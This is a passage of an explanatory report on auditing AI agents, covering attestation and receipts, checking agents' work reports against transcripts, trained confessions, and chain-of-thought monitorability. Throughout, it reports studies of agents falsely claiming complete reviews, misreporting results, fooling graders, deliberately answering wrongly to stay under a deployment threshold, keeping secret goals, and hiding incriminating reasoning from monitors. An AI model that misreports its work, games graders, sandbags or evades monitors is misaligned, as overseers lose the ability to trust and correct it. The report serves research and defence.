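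Other methods vary greatly in how much computation they add. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical reruns on H100s with an overhead of about 1.8%, although an older A100 gave different results. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites an overhead of about 34% for another system that makes outputs repeatable. *TensorCommitments* (2026) avoids a full rerun by having the provider commit to the model's internal values, which adds 0.97% to the provider's work and requires the verifier to do 0.12% of the work of one pass through the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a result without revealing the model, were still impractical in late 2025. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that proving an output of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

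Rerunning everything would roughly double the computing. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that this cancels the benefit of outsourcing the work, and recommends checking a sample instead. For closed models such as Claude, only the provider or someone it trusts with the parameters could run these checks.

A successful rerun shows that the model produced this text from this prompt, but the prompt may contain false information. An operator could insert a false tool result, and a rerun would still reproduce the model's response to it. A receipt from the service with a hash of what it actually returned would expose the substitution, because the hash would not match the false result.

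### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

**Privacy.** A public log of an agent's calls could expose the agent's owner, even though Sello encrypts the receipts. Anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. An observer might learn that one token used a clinic's booking system 12 times in a week, though not who owned the token. Changing tokens often would make such patterns harder to follow but give the owner more tokens to track. An owner who loses the decryption key can never read the old receipts again, and a thief who obtains it could read them all, since the encrypted receipts are public.

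Attestation evidence can also include personal data or details of the operator's systems. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attester can require the verifier to identify itself or even to attest its own software before sending anything sensitive.

Receipts need little computing. Adding them to thousands of services probably takes more work, but nobody has measured how much. Attestation is slower and more expensive to run. Jin and colleagues' agent and guardrails took 25–38% longer inside the enclave, plus about a tenth of a second to create each attestation. Their server cost only 19 cents an hour, though that was 18.5 times the price of a basic one, mainly because the enclave needed more memory. An operator could limit attestation to the runs that matter most, such as those that can make payments or delete data.

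Operators often want to keep their prompts and code private. A verifier learns little from the hash of an unknown program, so attestation alone cannot show that secret code has any particular property (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Jin and colleagues propose measuring only the public guardrail and loading the private agent afterwards as data. An agent that could run any command inside the enclave might still bypass the guardrail, so they suggest restricting the private part to prompts.

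*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes another option, in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the secret code and issues a verdict tied to the code's hash. An auditor could later confirm, without seeing the code, that an agent ran the version the model inspected. The verdict would still rest on the model's judgment, and an operator might be able to write code that misled the model.

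## Testing the agent's own report against its transcript

The person who gave an agent its task usually reads only the final report. Few services sign receipts for the calls agents make to them, but an auditor can check each claim in the report against the transcript if the transcript's chain of custody is sound.

### Splitting a report into claims

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every statement in the report that a record could confirm or refute, including numbers and words such as "all", "fixed" and "verified".
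2. Write down what each claim covers: which files, which version, under what conditions.
3. Find the record that would settle it. A record made after the report counts only if it concerns the same thing in the same state.
4. Mark the claim supported, contradicted or unresolved, and note the entry that decided it.

Suppose that the agent that fetched 31 of the 40 files had written a longer report:

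| Claim | What the records contain | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 40 files" | 31 fetches in the tool-call log | Contradicted |
| "I saved my findings to findings.md" | The write command, and the file | Supported |
| "refunds.py lets a customer claim the same refund twice" | The faulty lines, in the version the agent read | Supported |
| "The service passes its tests" | Passing results from one of four test folders | Supported for one folder, unresolved for the rest |
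| "No customer has exploited this" | Nothing, since the agent never opened the payment records | Unresolved |

The first claim would be unresolved if the agent could have read files by a route that the log does not cover.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, use similar rules with one difference. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it clearly asserts more than the records establish. By that definition, the claim about the tests is unfaithful, even though the tests in the other three folders might pass. An auditor who splits the claim, as in the table, can report both that the agent had no grounds for the wider statement and that nobody yet knows whether it is true.

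### Reviews that agents did not finish

OverclaimBench, a set of tests that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this check to agents' claims that they covered everything in their instructions. In its five tasks, agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security faults, review a cloud-infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each collection of files fitted within every model's text limit, so no agent had to skip files. Agents were also asked in the prompts to report how they had scoped their reviews.

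Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own coding software, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program used the tool calls to list the files each agent had touched, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with that list. Each task also contained one to four planted defects.

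| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports on those runs, 80.4% were misleading, meaning they fell into one of the last two rows. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

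The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs but was never silent about the gap. Grok-4.6 made only eight such claims in 82 incomplete runs but was silent about the gap in 54. An auditor who checks only the claims in a report would miss most of Grok's unfinished reviews, so the list of claims to check should also include any instruction the report doesn't mention.

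Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file, probably because of the files they left unread. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap at least let their users know that work remained, though they missed even more defects, partly because many of those runs came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot.

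A true claim to have reviewed every file may still be weak evidence of a thorough review. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file. But when their reviews were incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. An operator that splits up large reviews may therefore get better coverage but should not expect more candid reports.

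### What a claim of completeness is worth

In these tests, agents completed 366 reviews and falsely claimed to have completed another 409. Smyth and colleagues did not record what agents reported about their coverage when they did complete a review. Even if the agents reported all 366 as complete, at most 47% of the 775 claims of completion would have been true. For individual models, this maximum ranges from 69% for Grok-4.6 to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed none of its 40 reviews but reported 22 as complete.

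In the same data, agents with incomplete reviews claimed completeness 52.8% of the time. Even if agents with complete reviews always claimed it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.528, or about 1.9. A claim of completeness is therefore weak evidence of a complete review.

How often such claims are true also depends on how often agents finish the work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims, and they refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Agents may finish ordinary reviews far more often. If they finished 90% of reviews and misreported the rest at the same rate, about 94% of their claims would be true. An operator could find its own figure by checking a random sample of its agents' reports.

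### False claims in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues first gathered 395 claims from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected it. The records were not enough to settle 56 of these claims, about one in seven. A model may give way to a user who is wrong, so the auditor should check a retraction like any other claim.

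The other 339 claims fall into four categories, which Yang and colleagues divide into 11 subtypes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong repository | Whether the required result exists, in the right place and under the required conditions |
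| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 | The full original output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent said a program never prints a certain message in test mode, but the user had a test run that contained it | Whether the evidence rules out other causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said its fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed | Which version or location the evidence concerns |

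Many of these reports described real work. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plug-in, ran a test that used a stand-in for the real program, and told the user that the plug-in should start normally. The test had passed in 19 milliseconds, but the plug-in hung as soon as the user tried it. Checking that the test passed would not have exposed the problem, so an auditor also has to check what the test covered.

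To see how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 other sessions and took one report from each where possible. Of the 435 that qualified as work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

The figure describes this sample and may not hold elsewhere. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to log their work, and abandoned sessions may have left no logs. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two people labelling independently. Some labels could also be disputed, because a claim can be unfaithful under these rules and still be true. But a report whose only doubtful claims were unresolved counted as having none, which would make the figure too low.

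False claims take time to sort out. In 286 of the challenged cases, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages, and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 complaints about agents from eight Reddit forums and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure. Agents misreporting their own actions was the fourth most common kind, at 10.3% of complaints. This figure includes only misreports that users noticed, and they may miss many others. In a survey, 73 experienced users rated this failure as serious but hard to notice, and those who considered such failures tended to check the agent's work by hand.

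The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not a failure rate. Mittal and colleagues found no relationship between how often Reddit users complained about a failure and how many survey participants had experienced it. Only half of the participants could describe a specific failure before reading any examples. An operator therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that its agents' reports are accurate.

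### Automating the check

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model receives a report and the transcript that precedes it, extracts the report's claims, and checks them for the four kinds of problem in the taxonomy. It returns a judgment on each claim, with supporting evidence.

On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When Yang and colleagues asked the same model directly whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector's F1 scores (which combine missed claims and false alarms) for faithful and unfaithful claims averaged 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the direct question.

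For example, only FaithDetector caught the false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when users had to press a "Load more" button. One of its false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The transcript showed that the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the file because the agent had never confirmed that it existed.

An auditor could use FaithDetector to decide which claims to examine first, though it would miss roughly one unfaithful claim in eight. The test left out claims that the human labellers could not settle, so it's unclear how well the detector would handle those. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

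Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look for signs of a false report inside the model. They record the model's internal state as an agent works, and train a simple classifier on the state at the first step, the last few steps and the final one to distinguish false claims of success from honest reports. They collected 3,210 runs from three small open-weight models, using some tasks that were impossible because, for example, a file was missing.

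Xu and colleagues measured how well FaithDetector ranked the runs by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.909 and 0.934, while the best results from two models that read the agents' output instead, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, were between 0.825 and 0.844. Both are much weaker than the model FaithDetector uses, so a stronger model reading the output might close the gap. Giving the two models the whole transcript worked no better overall than giving them the last 30%.

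The classifier's scores were already higher during runs that ended in a false report, so Xu and colleagues used them to decide when to interrupt the agent and tell it to review its evidence. With neutral instructions, the interruptions cut the rate of false reports from the model Qwen3-8B from 73.6% to 16.4%. Instructing the agent to be honest alone brought the rate down to 33.1%. Across six combinations of model and instructions, the interruptions reduced false reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

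Only someone who runs the model can read its internal state, so for a closed model the auditor would need the provider's help. A high score also doesn't show which claim in the report is false.

### Error, carelessness and deception

A false claim is an honest mistake if the agent's information supported it. It is careless if the agent had contrary evidence, or no evidence, and did not check. It is deceptive if the agent made it to mislead.

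Errors are easiest to see in agents that have little information. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, gave agents tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw only camera images, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to finish by reporting the result. Doubao-Seed-1.8 left the home in the right state in 40.4% of episodes, and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. But Doubao both did the task and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, and InternVL in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps before making a report. Doing a task and recognising that it is done are evidently separate abilities, and an agent can fail at the second without any reason to mislead.

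This explanation fits OverclaimBench less well, because the agents' tool calls showed which files they had opened. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded convincing summaries, or that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported. In the second case, the agents would never have learned that finishing the work matters more than saying it is finished. Neither explanation requires the agents to have planned to deceive the user.

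Whether a model admits failure can even depend on accidents of training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, changing only the random choices made during training. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, moved the share of failures admitted between 19% and 85%. Such differences are hard to explain by any goal the model had.

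An auditor should first establish whether the report is true, which does not require determining intent. The 31 fetches are compatible with error, carelessness or deception, and nine files remain unreviewed in each case. If auditors had to prove intent before calling a report false, many false reports would go unchallenged. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because they think a transcript alone cannot establish it.

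Intent matters more when the auditor decides what to examine next. If a tool returned an incomplete list of files, the auditor should check the other reports that relied on that tool. If the agent ran a command whose only use was to make the log look complete, the auditor should look for tampering throughout the transcript and rely more on outside records.

### What self-reports are good for

A long transcript may contain thousands of entries, and the agent's final report is often the quickest guide to them. If the agent reports a fault in refunds.py, the auditor can go straight to the entries for that file. The agent may also disclose a problem that would otherwise be hard to find. The agents in OverclaimBench left 774 reviews incomplete and admitted this in 152 of them.

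An admission is usually easier to check than a denial. If an agent says it skipped nine named files, the auditor only needs to search the transcript for fetches of those files, but checking a claim that nothing went wrong means reviewing the whole transcript.

Developers have tried to train models to admit misbehavior more often. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers and then writes a separate report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the answer's score, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

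OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

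*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess even when it could fool the grader. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model could instead point to the lines of code where it cheated. If the grader accepts that account more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than lying.

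One of OpenAI's experiments supports this argument. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet the model became more honest in them during training, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

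The argument is weaker when a model denies a fault, because the grader must then check the whole answer. If the grader missed cheating in the answer, it may also miss the false denial. An auditor should therefore follow up every confession, but should not treat a report that admits no faults as proof that the work was sound.

Confessions can also leave out the reason for a fault. In one test that Barak and colleagues ran after more training, the model had information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it did this to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it receives in its confession and still not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

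Training a model to admit factual errors may also make it more likely to admit to a hidden goal. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. Next, they gave it longer tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep that goal secret. When they questioned it afterwards, its answers distinguished runs with a secret goal from runs without one almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. GPT-4.1 without this training denied having a secret goal every time and scored zero.

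The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the goal, depending on the task. Multiple-choice questions worked better than open ones. But the secret goals were written in the model's instructions, where an auditor with the full instructions could have read them, and the model admitted to them whether or not it had carried them out. These tests do not show whether the method would expose a goal that a model had picked up in training, which is a harder problem.

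Training a model to confess could also change how it does its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest behaviour in an add-on that stays switched off while the model works.

An agent that reliably admits its failures may stop doing so after further training. Feng and colleagues made their models more consistent by penalising them for drifting from their original behaviour on failed attempts. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the penalty cut the share of failures that the model falsely reported as successes from 27% to 14%, and the share it didn't mention from 21% to 2%. In the smaller models, it also lowered the share of puzzles they solved. All these models are far smaller than the ones companies use as agents, and some other model families varied less. Still, an operator that relies on its agent's admissions should test them again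 whenever the provider updates the model.

### Asking the agent why it acted

An auditor who can still question the agent may want to ask why it skipped the nine files. The value of the answer depends partly on what information the agent has. A model given only the transcript in a new session has no more evidence than the auditor, and a model in an old session whose history the harness has condensed may have less. In the original session, the model can also draw on the internal states behind its earlier text. Barak and colleagues suggest this might make its account more accurate but have not yet tested the idea.

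An agent's explanation of a decision may have little to do with what caused it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation after the decision, in a separate computation. That computation might draw on whatever drove the decision, or it might produce a plausible story from the decision alone. If the explanation leaves out something known to have influenced the model, a reader cannot tell from the transcript which happened.

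People also have difficulty explaining their own choices accurately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choice. Many did not notice that the researchers had switched the photographs, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. The paper adds that people's accounts of their own thinking can still be useful evidence, depending on what the researcher asks and how.

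Researchers disagree about how well language models can observe their own internal states. Some experiments test this by altering a model's internal state and asking whether it notices. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added cases in which they used the prompt to push the model towards an idea, without tampering with its internal state. Four open-weight models often reported internal tampering in these cases too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far does not establish that models monitor their own states.

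*Introspective Coupling* (2026) presents more favourable evidence. It reports that models trained to explain their own behaviour could describe it better than their training examples did, even after the behaviour had drifted from those examples. Such training might improve an agent's explanations, but an auditor would need evidence that it worked for the kind of decision being audited.

An auditor may be able to check parts of an explanation directly against the log. If the agent says it skipped the nine files because the hosting service refused the requests, the log should contain nine errors. If it says the files looked like routine configuration, the log may contain nothing to check this against, and the auditor would have to run an experiment.

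*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such a test as changing one thing in the prompt, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation reflects the change. The auditor could run the review 20 times with the original file names and 20 times with names that do not suggest configuration files. If the agent skips the nine files in 18 of the first 20 runs but in only three of the others, the names clearly affect its decision. If it still blames a lack of time in most of those 18 runs, the auditor has good reason to doubt the same excuse in the original run. If it mentions the names, its explanation becomes more credible, though something else could still have caused the original omission.

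## Testing chain of thought as a record of reasoning

When an auditor asks an agent why it skipped nine files, the agent generates a new answer after the fact. Its chain of thought looks like better evidence of its reasons because it was written before the decision. But an auditor can't read it like a log, because writing it is part of how the agent reasons, and the text is only partly a description of that reasoning.

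A model produces text one token at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. On longer problems, it writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps, much as people do long multiplication on paper. This text is a trace in the historian's sense, because the model needed it to reach the answer. A remark such as "these look like routine configuration files" is closer to testimony, because the model might have skipped the files even if it hadn't written the remark. Both kinds can appear in the same paragraph with nothing to distinguish them. Unlike a harness, which logs tool calls by a fixed rule, a model has no fixed rule for which parts of its reasoning it writes down.

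### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how well a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the output. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect a given behaviour by reading the available records.

Faithfulness and monitorability don't guarantee each other. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model whose output is faithful but in French, which is no use to a monitor that can't read French. A later post by the same OpenAI team, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), describes an agent that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not completely faithful, but any monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. The team therefore measures monitorability, and considers complete faithfulness too strict a requirement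 and hard or impossible to measure.

Early research focused on faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and a team at Anthropic in 2025, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer D. If the hint changed the model's answer but the model never mentioned it, the written reasoning had left out something that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a plausible chain of thought can omit or misrepresent what drove the answer.

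Li and colleagues also sort the records that people loosely call "the model's reasoning" into four access tiers. The last column shows how the tiers apply to the records of a typical agent run.

| Tier | What it contains | What may be lost or added | Who can usually examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | The model's activations, the numbers it computes at each step | Nothing, but it is very hard to interpret | Whoever runs the model |
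| II. Raw chain of thought | The reasoning text as the model generated it | Anything the model did not write down | The provider, or an operator running an open-weight model |
| III. Processed chain of thought | A summary or filtered version | Doubts, backtracking and corrections may disappear, and the text may seem more coherent than the original | The operator, if it requested summaries |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The account in the final report or on the screen | The wording may aim at clarity or persuasion | The user |

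Most auditors of commercial agents work with tiers III and IV, but nearly all the research below uses tiers I and II, so its findings may not apply to summaries.

### Two cases in which the properties come apart

Li and colleagues ran two studies to show why each property needs its own evidence. In the first, the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security faults. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from the model's activations whether its reasoning contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. These scores proved little by themselves, because the model was rereading its own text, and classifiers that used only the text did about as well.

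They therefore took the part of the model's activations that tracked the identification of a vulnerability and replaced it with an average value. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they did the same to random parts. This is some evidence that the stated step helped produce the answer, although it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

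Next, a jury of three OpenAI models used the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer to judge whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. On DeepSeek-14B's work, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have agreed 53% of the time. Across three models' work, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one incorrect analysis that the jury accepted, DeepSeek-14B argued that hidden null characters in a piece of text could make a program write past the end of its memory. This could not happen, because the program's functions all stop at the first null character.

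A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original labels, so the jurors probably misjudged it. If Li and colleagues had blamed unfaithful reasoning, they would have tried to fix the wrong thing. The jurors were older models, and Li and colleagues expect today's best models to be better monitors. Even so, an auditor who uses a model to read reasoning should first test it on cases with known answers, including some where the reasoning is persuasive but wrong.

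In the second study, DeepSeek-14B answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. It chose the endorsed option 112 times when it saw the statement, and in 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the statement. A monitor then correctly classified all 22 answers in a balanced set as changed or unchanged.

The monitor's success did not show that the chain of thought was faithful, or even useful. The changed answers all matched the hint and the others were all correct, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The model referred to the expert in 73% of the selected chains of thought, but this does not establish how the hint affected the answer. Li and colleagues also ran seven tests in which they copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, to see whether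 this restored the original answer. None identified a compact part of the model that controlled the behaviour. Such a part might not exist, or the tests might have missed it.

### Licensing statements

Li and colleagues propose attaching a licensing statement to every claim about a chain of thought, so that evidence for one property is not mistaken for evidence for another. The statement lists the property claimed, the access tier and record examined, and each link in the argument from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict. Each link is supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported, and not licensed if any of them is unsupported. If some links are assumed and the rest are supported, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should explain how to test the assumptions.

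Their example is a university that audits a tutoring assistant for deference to false claims of authority. On the evidence of the second study:

- The university may use the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, because the monitor passed its test.
- It may treat the final answer as based on the written reasoning only conditionally, because nobody has tested that link.
- It may not show students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because the tests did not support that link.

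Even the first conclusion is limited. The monitor in the study had access to the correct answers, which a university might not have for its students' questions. Even if the 22 cases had been a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence.

The same method works for the review of 40 files. Suppose the auditor wants to report that the agent skipped nine files because it took them for routine configuration, and the only evidence is a remark in the provider's summary of the reasoning. The auditor has to assume that the summary reflects the raw text, that the raw text reflects the computation, and that the remark influenced what the agent did. At best, the evidence supports the conclusion only if these assumptions hold. The auditor could report that the summary contains the remark without making any of them. Renaming the files and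 rerunning the task would help test why the agent skipped them, without relying on the text.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI presented 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which Guan and colleagues describe in detail. Researchers can measure a monitor's accuracy only if they already have the right answer about the model's behaviour, and the evaluations obtain it in three ways:

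- **Intervention:** researchers change something in the prompt and measure whether behaviour changes, then ask whether a monitor can find the cause. In one test, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge. One chain of thought included "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."
- **Process:** the model solves a problem that has only a few known solution methods, and the monitor looks for one of them. For example, a physics student who works out the speed of a short-lived particle from the distance it travels must use some form of relativity.
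- **Outcome property:** the result itself reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of that.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of cases of misbehavior the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues chose this measure because models misbehave at different rates, and common alternatives such as the F1 score change with that rate even if the monitor catches and clears the same shares.

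Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The difference is 60 points, so the hint must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least that share gets a full detection score. In Guan and colleagues' example, though, the model actually followed the hint in 80 of every 85 hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a full score.

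Chance can also distort the score. Guan and colleagues originally kept every question on which the hint seemed to have a positive effect. But a hint with no real effect will look positive about half the time by chance. In their April 2026 correction, they used 60% of the samples to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score. An apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run disappeared after this change because it had come from noise.

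OpenAI reported that monitors reading the chain of thought were substantially more effective than monitors reading only actions and final answers in almost every setting. Monitors that read everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Asking the model a follow-up question also helped, but less so when the monitor could read only the answer and not the new reasoning. Auditors who can question an agent but cannot see its raw reasoning may therefore gain less from follow-up questions.

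Monitoring was weak in some tests that matter for audits of final reports. In one group, the model lacked a tool or information it needed, and the tests counted it as misbehavior if the model claimed to have finished or hid the problem. Guan and colleagues found some cases in which the chain of thought gave no sign of the lie, probably because such a lie takes no reasoning. False claims of completion, like those in the file reviews, may therefore be among the hardest things to detect from a chain of thought. Monitoring also worked very poorly in a test of whether models judged personal anecdotes more kindly to please the user.

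### Control over the text, and correct answers with invalid reasoning

A chain of thought is more trustworthy if the model can't easily shape it for a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* measured this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. The 13 models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, even though they often noted in their reasoning that they were failing. Longer reasoning was harder to control.

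These figures are already out of date for OpenAI's newer models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, quotes OpenAI's results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-6 Astra controlled 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Auditors can no longer assume that a model is unable to mislead people through its chain of thought, though being able to control the text doesn't mean that a model uses it that way.

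Reasoning can also be a poor record when the model isn't trying to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The reasoning is valid if the model defines each quantity before using it, derives it from the right quantities, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity the question asks for.

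Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch only on valid solutions. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, the model answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a quick reader would have missed them.

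In another experiment, they trained models on solutions in which they had shuffled the words in 10% of the sentences. These models were about as accurate as the original model, although none of their reasoning passed the checks. A text can evidently help a model reach an answer without being a valid explanation of it.

The models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than the models companies use as agents, and the experiments did not measure faithfulness. A large model might do much better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent reasoned soundly because the outcome was correct, especially when the task is harder than those the agent normally handles. If an agent correctly reports a security fault but its written argument depends on a file it never opened, the auditor should accept the finding and reject the argument.

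### How training can spoil the record

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and penalises any mention of cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less. In the second case, the model still cheats, but its chain of thought is less likely to show it.

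In 2025, OpenAI found that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging the agent's attempts to subvert tests. OpenAI has since tried to keep graders from scoring chains of thought, because its research showed that direct grading can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts.

Other kinds of training may have similar effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model penalised for drifting from its original behaviour cheated with unfaithful reasoning, while the model trained without that penalty cheated with faithful reasoning. Two runs are too few to establish a general rule, but Feng and colleagues found that a related penalty made models more honest about failed attempts, so a training method that improves final reports may not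 improve the chain of thought.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally exposed reasoning to graders. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of its training. Graders also saw reasoning from the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not settled on a clear policy.

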